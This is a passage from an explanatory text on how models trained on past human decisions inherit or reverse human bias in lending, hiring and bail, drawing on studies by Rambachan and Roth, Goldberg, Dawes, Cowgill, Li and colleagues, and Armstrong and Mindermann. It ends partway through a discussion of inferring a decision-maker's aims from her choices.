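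Rambachan and Roth prove the theorem for police searches, where prejudice lowers the bar for a search and so raises the predicted chance of one. They treat hiring as the same model with the sign of τ reversed, and lending works like hiring. They also conclude that, for any fixed cut-off on the model's estimate, every member of group R whom the bank approves with a model trained on a more prejudiced officer would also get a loan with a model trained on a less prejudiced one. The theorem compares degrees of bias, so it doesn't show whether a model is more or less fair than the officer it copies.

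Rambachan and Roth illustrated their theorem with the New York stop-and-frisk records. Using half of the stops in which police had searched someone, they estimated how likely a search was to find contraband. In the other half, they recorded a search as not having happened if this estimate fell below a threshold, which they set lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones. They then widened the gap between the thresholds in steps. As the Black share of the remaining searches rose from 80% to 95%, a model trained to predict these artificial decisions put more and more Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk. Because they created the bias themselves, the exercise is not evidence about New York's police. It shows that the theorem, which they prove for an ideal predictor, also describes an ordinary fitting method on real records.

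Their model has no commission, but the same argument covers one. When a loan earns the officer a commission, her bar drops by κ. A larger κ can only add approvals, so the model's estimate for such loans rises or stays the same. Outside group R the bar becomes 0.55 and the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.875. If the file has a column for commissions, the model attaches the increase to that column. If it doesn't, the model attaches the increase to whatever the commissioned loans had in common, perhaps a type of loan or a branch, and could still favour those loans after the bank abolished commissions.

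Without that column, the model also combines the two influences. If half of the applications from group R carried a commission, its estimate for the group would be the average of 0.50 and 0.625, about 0.56, which hides part of her prejudice.

### Models that beat the judge they copy

A model trained on an officer's decisions drops most of the officer's random inconsistency, because it gives identical applicants the same estimate. It can therefore be more accurate than the officer, and psychologists found cases of this more than fifty years ago.

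Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used these scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to that person's ratings without using the diagnoses. He then measured how well the ratings and the formulas each predicted the diagnosis, using a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

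The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31. The formula beat the psychologist it came from in 86% of cases, and no psychologist beat the formula by much. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the profiles and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the formula still won 72% of the time.

His mathematics shows where the advantage comes from. The two correlations are

judge = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

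model = G·Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G measures how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with the best one. C captures any skill that a weighted sum misses, such as spotting a telling combination of scores. The averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The model's correlation with the diagnosis is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's correlation is reduced by about 0.07 because the ratings do not follow the formula exactly, but the skill that the formula misses adds back about 0.05.

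Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average reached 0.35, while a formula fitted to it reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove.

A study of graduate admissions is better known, but its evidence is weaker. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes the study, which Dawes first published in 1971. The University of Oregon's psychology department admitted 111 students between 1964 and 1967, and in 1969 its faculty rated them from "dropped out" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ones. A linear model that predicted the committee's ratings from test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college reached 0.25. But the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only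 23 students for the 0.19, and a correlation from 23 people can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The study also included only admitted students, so the applicants the committee liked least are missing.

Dawes had explained such results by suggesting that a model extracts the valid principles a person follows imperfectly, provided the person's lapses are not "systematically related to the variables the decision maker is considering". The following year, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew the explanation, though not the results, and wrote "I was wrong". An assistant had built 10,000 linear models for each task, choosing the weights at random except for their direction, so that, for example, better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. These models did about as well as the models of the experts, or better. Giving every variable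 the same weight did better still.

| What people predicted | People | Model of the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (80 Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (41 Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon faculty's ratings (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

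A model trained on a judge's decisions can be more accurate than the judge without capturing how the judge thinks. Most of the gain in these tasks probably came from adding up sensible variables in the same way every time. Dawes concluded that linear models are "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data too easily. This makes it hard to infer a person's aims from the weights of a model that predicts her decisions well, since quite different weights would have predicted them nearly as well.

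Dawes knew of one published exception, a 1976 study in which models of loan officers did slightly worse than the officers themselves. The 43 officers used the financial ratios of 60 firms to judge which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They got 74% right, and the models got 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they copied. Whether copying helped therefore depended on how the analyst prepared the inputs. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were 80% correct.

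Training a model to copy human decisions does not remove a bias that runs in a consistent direction. Goldberg quotes a warning from two psychologists that if judges share a misconception and so give some information the wrong weight, the model will do the same. Dawes's random weights all pointed in the right direction, whereas Franglen's program at St George's reproduced the panel's bias, and its 90–95% correlation with the panel measured how closely it did so.

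The same would be true of the loan officer if her noise were as likely to be positive as negative and the model could see p, her estimate. Her chance of approving someone would then be above one half exactly when p was above the bar for that person. A bank that approved whenever the model put that chance above 0.50 would get her decisions without the noise. The bar would still be 0.60 for most people and 0.70 for group R, and the bank would apply it every time.

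### How a cut-off enlarges a gap

Real models are not given p, and without it a cut-off can produce a larger gap between groups than the officer's decisions did. Suppose two groups of equally good applicants have identical records, and the officer approved 60% of one and 40% of the other. The model estimates a 0.60 probability of approval for everyone in the first group and 0.40 for everyone in the second. A bank that approves whenever the estimate exceeds 0.50 approves all of the first group and none of the second, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

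The officer had approved 40% of the second group because her decisions varied between applicants, partly through noise and partly because of what she knew about them. The cut-off removes that variation. This consistency gave Goldberg's formulas their advantage, but here it means that everyone in the group is rejected.

The effect is usually milder because records differ. Suppose the file contains a credit grade, and each group has equal numbers in grades A, B and C.

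| Credit grade | Officer approved, first group | Officer approved, second group | Model approves, first group | Model approves, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | all | all |
| B | 60% | 40% | all | none |
| C | 20% | 10% | none | none |
| Overall | 57% | 40% | 67% | 33% |

The gap widens from 17 points to 33, and all of it is now in grade B. If the bank moved the cut-off to 0.65, it would approve grade A from both groups and nobody else, and the gap would vanish, but the model's estimates would be as biased as before. An auditor who looked only at approval rates could therefore pass a model at one cut-off and fail it at another, so it makes sense to check the estimates too.

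A bank could avoid enlarging the gap by approving each applicant at random, with a probability equal to the model's estimate. That would restore the officer's approval rates of 60% and 40%, but also the arbitrariness that the bank presumably bought the model to remove. Ranking applicants and lending to the top 100 has the same problem as a fixed cut-off, because in the simplest case above every member of the first group would rank ahead of every member of the second.

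### Leaving out the group variable

An obvious remedy is to delete the column that records the group, and the law may require this. Whether it works depends on how much the other columns reveal about the group. A feature that stands in for another is called a proxy. For example, a college name can be a proxy for sex, and a postcode for ethnicity.

Suppose the officer sees 200 equally good applicants and approves 50% of the 100 in group R and 75% of the 100 outside it. Ninety members of group R live in the north of the city and ten in the south, while ten of the others live in the north and 90 in the south. The engineer deletes the group column and keeps the postcode. In the north the officer approved 45 members of group R and on average 7.5 of the others, so the model estimates a 0.525 probability of approval for anyone who lives there. In the south it estimates 0.725. The average estimate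 is then 0.545 for group R and 0.705 for the rest.

Deleting the column has narrowed the gap in the estimates from 25 points to 16. It has also lowered the estimate for the ten northerners outside group R, against whom the officer had no prejudice, from 0.75 to 0.525. If the bank sets its cut-off at 0.60, it approves everyone in the south and no one in the north. It therefore approves 90 people outside group R and ten members of the group. The officer had approved 50 members of group R.

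Deletion would have worked better if both groups had been spread evenly across the city. The postcode would then have carried no information about group, and everyone would have got 0.625. At the other extreme, if all of group R and nobody else had lived in the north, deletion would have changed no estimate. Rambachan and Roth point out more generally that when the recorded features identify the group perfectly, a model without the group column gives the same predictions as a model with it. Files with many columns come closer to identifying the group perfectly than a single postcode does, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. This is why Amazon's edits to its hiring models may not have been enough.

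Between the extremes, Rambachan and Roth show that when the group column is deleted, more bias in the decider can even shift the gap in favor of the group the decider is biased against. Suppose the officer at first approved 75% of everyone, then turned against group R and refused loans to its ten members in the south, but changed no other decisions. Approvals in the south would drop to 67.5%, and the model would lower its estimate for everyone there, most of whom are not in group R. The average estimate would then be about 0.74 for group R and 0.68 for the others.

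An engineer can sometimes do better by keeping the group column during training and then entering every new applicant as outside group R. In the example with 50% and 75%, the model learns that the group column accounts for the whole difference and the postcode for none of it, so everyone gets 0.75. This removes only the prejudice tied to the group column. If the officer also looked down on the north because of who lives there, the model would still penalize northern postcodes. The method also requires someone to know which groups the decision-makers treated badly and to have recorded who belongs to them.

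### Judges and mugshots

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) examined judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. By law, these decisions should depend on a prediction of the defendant's risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model to predict whether the judge would detain each defendant. A version given only the pixels of the defendant's mugshot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the decisions, depending on the measure of accuracy. Actual detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between defendants in the top and bottom quarters of the photo model's predictions, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

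Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the model relied only on information in the photographs that researchers already knew to matter, such as race. They controlled for age, sex, race and skin colour, and for four traits that psychologists study in faces: dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. These controls, alone or together, did not much reduce the model's predictive power, and together they explained 22.3% of the variation in its predictions. Deleting the race column from such a model would therefore have left most of its response to faces intact.

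To find out what else the model was responding to, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered mugshots by computer to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention while changing as little else as possible. They showed pairs of these images to online participants, who guessed which face the model rated as more likely to be jailed. The participants began only slightly above chance and, with feedback, reached nearly 70% accuracy. When asked to describe the difference, many said it was whether the person looked well-groomed. Ludwig and Mullainathan then held grooming constant and repeated the procedure, and participants named a second feature, a heavy or rounded face.

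Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 percentage points for heaviness of face. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the photographs predict what judges do, and they don't claim that a face predicts what a defendant will do. "Predictable variation" is also only part of the variation, because much of what judges decide follows no pattern that a model can find. A correlation doesn't show that the face caused the decision, since an unkempt defendant might differ in some way that the judge could properly consider. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the two features did not seem to stand in for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in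 which participants acted as judges and saw criminal records and randomly altered faces. Participants detained the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often, which shows that such features can sway a decision, at least when no one's liberty is at stake.

After checking whether differences in risk could explain the pattern, Ludwig and Mullainathan attribute it to judicial error as a working assumption. Even if they are right, we cannot tell from the decisions alone whether the judges disliked scruffy people or wrongly believed they were more likely to abscond.

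Whether an imitation model copies this error depends on the data the engineer gives it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also modelled judges' decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, and concluded that a key problem appears to be that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. If a judge reacts to untidy hair and the file contains no photographs, her reactions are random as far as the model can detect and mostly average out, except where a recorded feature happens to be correlated with untidy hair. If the engineer adds the photographs to predict the judge better, the model will learn to recommend jail for untidy people, and it will score higher on the usual test for a decision label, which is agreement with the judge.

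## Training a model to predict the outcome instead

A bank that wants its model to do better than copy its loan officer can train it on whether borrowers repaid. The label then leaves out the officer's opinion of the borrower, but that opinion still shapes the data because repayment is known only for the loans she approved, which is called the selective labels problem. Her prejudice therefore still affects the model, and the effect can be the opposite of what most people would expect.

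### One file, three labels

Suppose some applicants in group R and some outside it look identical on paper. In each group, a quarter of these applicants have a true chance of repaying of 0.5, a quarter 0.6, a quarter 0.7 and a quarter 0.8. The officer meets the applicants and can tell who has which chance. She earns no commission and makes no random errors, so she requires a chance of at least 0.70 from group R and 0.60 from everyone else.

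Outside group R she lends to people whose chances of repaying are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and they repay at an average rate of 0.70. In group R she lends only to people at 0.7 and 0.8, who repay at an average rate of 0.75. An engineer who trains a model on these borrowers will get an estimate of 0.70 for every applicant outside group R and 0.75 for every applicant in it. The model gives higher estimates to the group she disfavours because she lent only to its members who were most likely to repay.

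Instead of discarding the refused applications, the engineer might record each one as an unpaid loan. Outside group R, 75% of applicants got a loan and 70% of those repaid, so the estimated repayment rate becomes 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. For group R it becomes 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375.

| Label and cases used for training | Estimate outside group R | Estimate for group R |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused, all applicants | 0.75 | 0.50 |
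| Repaid or not, approved applicants only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Repaid or not, all applicants, refusals counted as unpaid | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| True average chance of repaying | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The groups are equally good, but none of the labels shows this. If the bank trained a model on the second label and set its cut-off at 0.72, it would lend to everyone in group R and nobody else. If it used the third label and a cut-off of 0.50, it would lend to everyone except group R.

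Rambachan and Roth call the pattern in the second row bias reversal, meaning that the more biased the decider is against a group, the better the trained model treats that group. With a bar of 0.80 for group R, the officer would lend only to its members at 0.8, and the model would estimate 0.80 for the whole group. In general, the outcome model's estimate for a member of group R with recorded features X is

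E(p | X, R = 1, p ≥ c + τ)

This is the average chance of repaying among those who met the raised threshold. Raising τ removes people from the bottom of that set, so the average among those who remain rises or stays the same. The estimate for everyone else does not depend on τ. Their paper proves this for police searches in Theorem 1 and extends it to hiring and lending in a corollary.

Prejudice makes police search more people in the disfavoured group, which can make a model's estimate for that group more accurate. Officers normally search people who behave suspiciously, so the records overstate how often an average pedestrian carries contraband. If officers were so prejudiced that they searched every Black pedestrian, this selection would disappear and the model's estimate for Black pedestrians would be correct. In lending, a more prejudiced officer makes the estimate for group R less accurate,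 raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 when the true repayment rate is 0.65. This error benefits group R, but the bank would find the true rate once it lent to all of the group's applicants.

The reversal also happens when the officer favours a group. If she lowered the bar to 0.50 to help some group, she would approve all of its members and they would repay at a rate of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The model would then rank the group she had helped below the rest. Rambachan and Roth note this implication for data from decision-makers who practise affirmative action.

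Private interest works in the same way, though their paper does not cover it. In the earlier case, the officer's estimates are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. Outside group R, she approves borrowers whose loans earn her no commission when her estimate is at least 0.60, and they repay at an average rate of 0.75. When a loan earns her a commission, she requires only 0.55, and these borrowers repay at an average rate of 0.725. A decision model learns that commissioned loans are more likely to be good. An outcome model learns that they are slightly worse, which is true of the loans she made but not of the people who applied.

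### What bias reversal depends on

The officer in this example has information that is missing from the file. Rambachan and Roth call such information unobservables, and without it bias reversal disappears. Suppose the file contained a credit grade that separated the four kinds of applicant perfectly. Members of group R at 0.7 and other people at 0.7 both repay 70% of the time, so the model would treat them alike. The data would still contain no repayment outcomes for members of group R at 0.6, because the officer's prejudice kept her from lending to any of them. The theorem doesn't apply to such cases, since it covers only combinations of features for which the decider approved someone.

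Random noise in an officer's decisions weakens the effect, but Rambachan and Roth prove that its direction stays the same if the noise is unrelated to the applicant's prospects and meets a technical condition that the normal distribution satisfies. If an officer approved people entirely by lottery, she would lend to a representative sample of each group, and the model would estimate 0.65 for both. Inconsistent decisions are bad for applicants, but they make an officer's records a better guide to the people she rejected.

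The model must also be able to identify the group, either from a group column or from other columns that give it away. An outcome model without a group column can pass on a reversal through these proxies, which people usually regard as a source of discrimination, just as a decision model passes on a prejudice. Finally, the proof assumes that the outcome is recorded honestly. If police planted evidence on Black pedestrians or overlooked it on white ones, the label would be biased and the result would no longer follow.

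Rambachan and Roth tested the reversal with the same New York stop-and-frisk records and artificial bias that they used for the decision model. They gave the simulated officers some private knowledge by letting the officers' rule use the reason that the real officer had recorded for each stop, such as carrying a suspicious object, and hiding that reason from the models. As they increased the bias, a model trained on whether the remaining searches found contraband put fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk. A model that counted everyone unsearched as carrying no contraband put more Black pedestrians in the top half, as the decision model had. The simulation did not test whether real officers' hunches contain as much information as the recorded reasons.

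A firm may stop using an inaccurate model that favours a group if the model loses it money. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits from the two kinds of model for a firm that inherits hiring records from a prejudiced decider and wants qualified workers from the disfavoured group. Jin proved that the two models earn the same average profit at one level of past prejudice. Below that level the outcome model earns more, and above it the decision model does. This is probably because the outcome model overestimates the group more as past prejudice increases. If the decider hired only the most brilliant members of a group, the group looks brilliant in the records, and a firm that relies on those records will hire badly. A profit-seeking firm would therefore have reason to choose the decision model, which treats the group worse, where past prejudice was strongest.

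### Noise as an accidental experiment

Rambachan and Roth's officer approves some people and refuses others with the same record because she knows more than the file shows. She might also do it because her mood changes, and Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, built a theory on that possibility. In his model, a recruiter's inconsistency is unrelated to the candidates' quality and can come from the weather or a sports result.

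Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, imagines a recruiter who repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate. Type 1 candidates pass interviews with probability p₁ and type 0 candidates with a lower probability p₀, but the recruiter has a taste for type 0. His mood varies, so he picks type 1 in a share q of cases, where q is at most one half. An engineer then trains a model to predict who ends up with an offer, and anyone the recruiter passed over counts as having none. This is the third label in the table. The model's estimates are qp₁ for type 1 and (1 − q)p₀ for type 0, so it picks type 1 whenever

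qp₁ > (1 − q)p₀

Suppose graduates of an obscure college pass 50% of interviews and graduates of a famous one pass 30%. If the recruiter picks the obscure college 40% of the time, the model estimates the chance of an offer as 0.20 for the obscure college and 0.18 for the famous one, so it always picks the obscure college and does better than the recruiter. If he picks the obscure college only 30% of the time, the estimates are 0.15 and 0.21, so the model always picks the famous college and does worse than he does. If his choices had no noise, he would never pick the obscure college, its graduates would never get offers, and the model would copy him exactly.

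The same label can therefore repeat a prejudice or reduce it. Even a model that reduces it still undervalues the obscure college, since 0.20 to 0.18 is a much smaller advantage than 50% to 30%. Only a recruiter who chose entirely at random would produce a file showing the full difference. Cowgill's result is compatible with the proof that this label inherits bias. A more prejudiced recruiter has a lower q, which lowers the model's estimate for type 1, but the estimate can still be high enough for the model to prefer type 1.

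Two of Cowgill's conclusions go against common practice. Training data from experts, which engineers usually prefer, may be less useful if experts are more consistent than novices, because their files then contain fewer accidental experiments. Engineers also like a model that fits the historical decisions closely, but models fit best where deciders were consistent, which is where they are most likely to repeat the deciders' bias.

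*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) then reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers for one of its offices. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, with more than a million features drawn from each résumé. The label was whether the applicant received an offer, so applicants whom recruiters had never interviewed counted as failures.

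The model gave roughly 800 of about 40,000 new applications at least a 10% chance of an offer. For each of these, a computer chose at random, with even odds, whether to give the applicant an interview automatically or send the application to the human screeners as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. The screeners on their own interviewed about half of the flagged candidates, and the random interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected. This last group provides the evidence, because without the experiment the company would never have learned how they performed.

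The candidates whom only the model chose passed their interviews 37% of the time. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept the offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The model also brought in more women, more members of racial minorities, and more people without a referral or a degree from an elite college, and the productivity gains came from these non-traditional candidates.

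Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of old files. But the paper is an unfinished draft with some comparisons left blank, and the figure for accepting offers is about 15% in its results section but 18% in its abstract. Cowgill also claims that the gains came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently in the past, as his theory predicts. However, the section for results on the role of noise is empty, so the experiment supports the theory less directly than it supports the model.

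Lawyers in Malaysia feared that young magistrates would defer to a sentencing tool, and the screeners in this experiment did defer to the model. Among flagged candidates who had not withdrawn, they agreed with it on 60% when they judged blind and on 85% when they knew what it had recommended. Cowgill also found that reading a model's weights, as the Commission for Racial Equality did at St George's, can mislead auditors about who gains from the model. A model may mark down inexperienced applicants and still help them, if the recruiters it replaces marked them down even more.

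### Exploring on purpose

A company can interview some applicants to find out how good they are, without relying on its recruiters to be inconsistent. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

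Li and colleagues trained two models to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, using only data on people the firm had interviewed. The first, an ordinary supervised model, picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The second used an upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, so among applicants with equal estimates it preferred those least like the people already in the data. The bonus was 1.96 times the uncertainty, so two applicants with estimates of 0.20 and uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.08 would score about 0.24 and 0.36. After each batch of 100 applicants, Li and colleagues added the new results to both models' training data.

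| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those interviewed | Estimated share of those interviewed whom the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose far better candidates than the recruiters by the firm's own standard, but they moved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates in opposite directions. The exploring model had no instruction to increase diversity. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average because they were rarer in the training data and tended to differ from the typical applicant in other recorded ways. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the share fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share. A supervised model with a quota also kept the share up, but only about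 10% of the people it chose would have been hired. Li and colleagues think this was because the quota fixed how many minority applicants the model took from each batch, however strong or weak the batch was.

The supervised model used the second label from the table, the one that can reverse bias, yet it roughly halved the minority share. In the lending example, the officer's private knowledge helped group R, but Li and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge here. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If strict screeners could see promise that the file did not show, the few people they let through should have done better in their interviews. They did no better, and possibly slightly worse. Recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standard fields that the researchers also had. Their choices were therefore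 a poor source of information of any kind. Where the supervised model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed about interviewed applicants, the firm hired between 5% and 8% of those ranked higher by the recruiter model and between 17% and 19% of those ranked higher by the supervised model.

The two hiring studies also show that the choice of label doesn't by itself determine whether a model treats a group better than the people it replaces. Cowgill's company used a label that inherits bias, yet its model brought in more minority candidates than the screeners did. The supervised model built by Li's team brought in fewer, even though its label can reverse bias. These results are consistent with the theorems, which compare models trained on the decisions of more and less prejudiced people. How a model compares with the people it replaces also depends on how noisy those people's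 decisions were, what they knew, and how the group performed when given a chance.

Li and colleagues used past records, so when a model picked someone the recruiters had never interviewed, the researchers had to estimate the result from similar people whom the firm did interview. The test of the screeners makes this fairly reasonable, and the researchers also found that the models would beat the recruiters when they used two other methods that did not rely on the same assumption. But the exploring model could learn only from candidates whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. A live trial would have given it more to learn from, and might have raised or lowered the minority share.

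### Defendants whom nobody released

Bail decisions have the same missing data problem, with higher stakes. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether he would have committed a crime if released. Courts that assign cases to judges at random make it possible to partly solve this problem, because their judges see similar mixes of defendants. Suppose judge A releases 90 of every 100 defendants and judge B releases 80. A researcher can use a model to pick the ten riskiest of the 90 people A released, treat them as jailed, and compare the crimes committed by the remaining 80 with those committed by the 80 B released. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. But the comparison works only for a model that is stricter than judge A, and it cannot show what would happen if a model released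 people whom every judge had jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of judges to compare a risk model with judges' decisions. Cowgill considers theirs one of the few clean comparisons of human and machine judgement, and calls its results on reducing demographic bias promising. Rambachan and Roth conclude from the same work that even experienced judges predict reoffending poorly.

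The missing outcomes also make such a model hard to audit. An auditor can't tell whether it recommends jail for Black defendants more often than for equally risky white ones without knowing how risky the jailed defendants were. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops statistical tools for this problem and applies them to bail decisions.

Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that a judge may care about several outcomes while the model predicts only one. She might release a slightly riskier defendant because in jail he would lose his job or leave his children with no one to look after them. If the model predicts only crime, her decision looks like a mistake. It may be one, or she may have chosen to give weight to something the model leaves out.

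### Outcomes that record somebody's judgement

Whether a loan was repaid is close to a plain fact, but many labels treated as outcomes are decisions that someone made later in the process. In both hiring studies the outcome was an interview result. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, employees interviewed the candidate, graded him on a rubric that included "cultural fit", and voted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' discretion may bias this measure, and they interpret their results as evidence on whether a model can improve the firm's decisions by the firm's own standards. A model that predicts interview results better than the recruiters do has learned the interviewers' preferences instead of the recruiters'.

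Cowgill's theory covers the case where the outcome itself is judged with bias. Suppose that type 1 candidates would pass 50% of fairly judged interviews and type 0 candidates 40%, but interviewers wrongly fail a quarter of the type 1 candidates who deserve to pass. The recorded pass rates are then 37.5% for type 1 and 40% for type 0. Even with a perfect experiment, in which a recruiter chose interviewees by lottery, a model trained on the results would learn to prefer type 0. Cowgill proves that once the grading is biased enough, no amount of noise in the selection can correct the bias.

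One answer is to use measures taken after hiring, and both studies have some. Cowgill's measure, lines of code, does not depend on an interviewer's impression. A programmer can write a lot of poor code, but the company relied on colleagues' reviews to prevent that. Li and colleagues had promotion records for only 233 workers and performance ratings for 180. Workers their models scored higher tended to have better ratings, while those the recruiters preferred tended to have worse ones, but a manager's rating is also an opinion.

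Bias can also enter a label that looks more objective than an interview. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing visits to the patients who need them most. It has billing records but no record of need, so it trains a model to predict how much each patient's care will cost next year. Two patients are equally ill. Doctors take one seriously and spend £8,000 on treating her, while the other sees doctors less often and gets £4,000 of treatment. The model will rank the second patient as much less needy. Every cost in the billing records reflects somebody's decision to treat, even though the records don't list approvals and refusals.

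Private interest can distort predictions in the same way. Suppose a clinic earns a fee for each scan of an insured patient, so its doctors scan 80% of insured patients but only 40% of the uninsured. In both groups 10% have the disease, and the doctors choose whom to scan without regard to symptoms. The clinic therefore finds the disease in 8% of insured patients and 4% of uninsured ones. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses, with unscanned patients counted as healthy, estimates the same 8% and 4% as the two groups' risks. The difference comes entirely from the fee. Training on scanned patients alone would give 10% for both groups, but only because the doctors scanned at random. Rambachan and Roth note that counting missing results as zero is common in some medical applications.

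The hospital, the clinic and the firm could each replace a bad label with a better one, but someone would have to decide what the model should predict. Li and colleagues measured an applicant's quality by whether the firm would hire them, partly because they had little information about job performance. When they changed the target from being hired to being offered a job, the supervised model's share of Black and Hispanic candidates fell from 4.2% to less than 2%. They could not have determined which target was right from the recruiters' past choices.

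The same is true of the loan officer's bank. Its outcome model learned which kinds of borrower repaid, and the bank set the cut-off of 0.60 by calculating its gains and losses. The officer's decisions affect the model only because they determined which loans were made. The model does not estimate what she was trying to achieve, and the bank did not seek such an estimate because it had already decided that the aim was to be repaid.

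## Inferring a decision-maker's aims from choices alone

The bank could instead try reward inference, which looks for the aims behind decisions. If a system could identify both the loan officer's wish for repaid loans and her dislike of group R from the file, the bank could keep only the first. But officers with quite different aims could all have applied a bar of 0.70 to group R and left the same file, so the file alone can't show which aims she had.

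### Three explanations of one bar

The prejudiced officer requires 0.70 from group R, while her mistaken colleague requires 0.60 from everyone but underestimates group R by 0.10. A third officer has accurate estimates and no prejudice, but her head office has ordered her to refuse anyone in group R below 0.70. Without noise or commissions, all three officers approve the same people.

The differences matter once a system acts on what it has inferred. Suppose it tries to do what the officer wants, and the next applicant is a member of group R whose true chance of repaying is 0.65.

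| Explanation | What the officer wants | Her estimate for him | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | Repaid loans, and few loans to group R | 0.65 | Refuse |
| Mistaken belief | Repaid loans | 0.55 | Approve |
| Instruction | Repaid loans, within head office's rules | 0.65 | Refuse until head office withdraws the rule |

Observing more decisions would narrow down the possible explanations only a little. Suppose defaults become more expensive and the proper bar rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The prejudiced officer now requires 0.85 from group R. The mistaken colleague also approves its members only from 0.85, because that is where her estimate reaches 0.75. The officer under instruction requires 0.75 from everyone, because the ordinary bar is now at least as high as head office's minimum. Her decisions would distinguish her from the other two, but the prejudiced officer and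 the mistaken colleague would make the same decisions as each other wherever the bar moved.

A system that mistook the colleague for a prejudiced officer would do harm by continuing to refuse people in group R on her behalf, even after she had seen accurate repayment figures and changed her mind.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this difficulty is. They describe a person by two things. The reward R scores each action in each situation by how much she values it. The planner p is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including her reasoning, her biases and her false beliefs. Her policy π, the rule that gives her action in each situation, is the planner applied to the reward:

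p(R) = π

A planner and a reward are "compatible" with an observed policy if together they produce it. The prejudiced officer has a flawless planner and a reward that includes a penalty for lending to group R. Her mistaken colleague has a reward that includes only the gains and losses on loans, and a planner that takes 0.10 off its estimate for group R. An analyst could put head office's instruction in the reward, by saying that the officer values obedience, or in the planner, by saying that it considers only the options she is allowed.

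Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so their result doesn't depend on a shortage of data. They prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. The officer's file is therefore compatible with her wanting loans to be repaid, and also with her wanting to bankrupt the bank but choosing loans very badly for that purpose. The theorem also establishes that for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward makes it do so.

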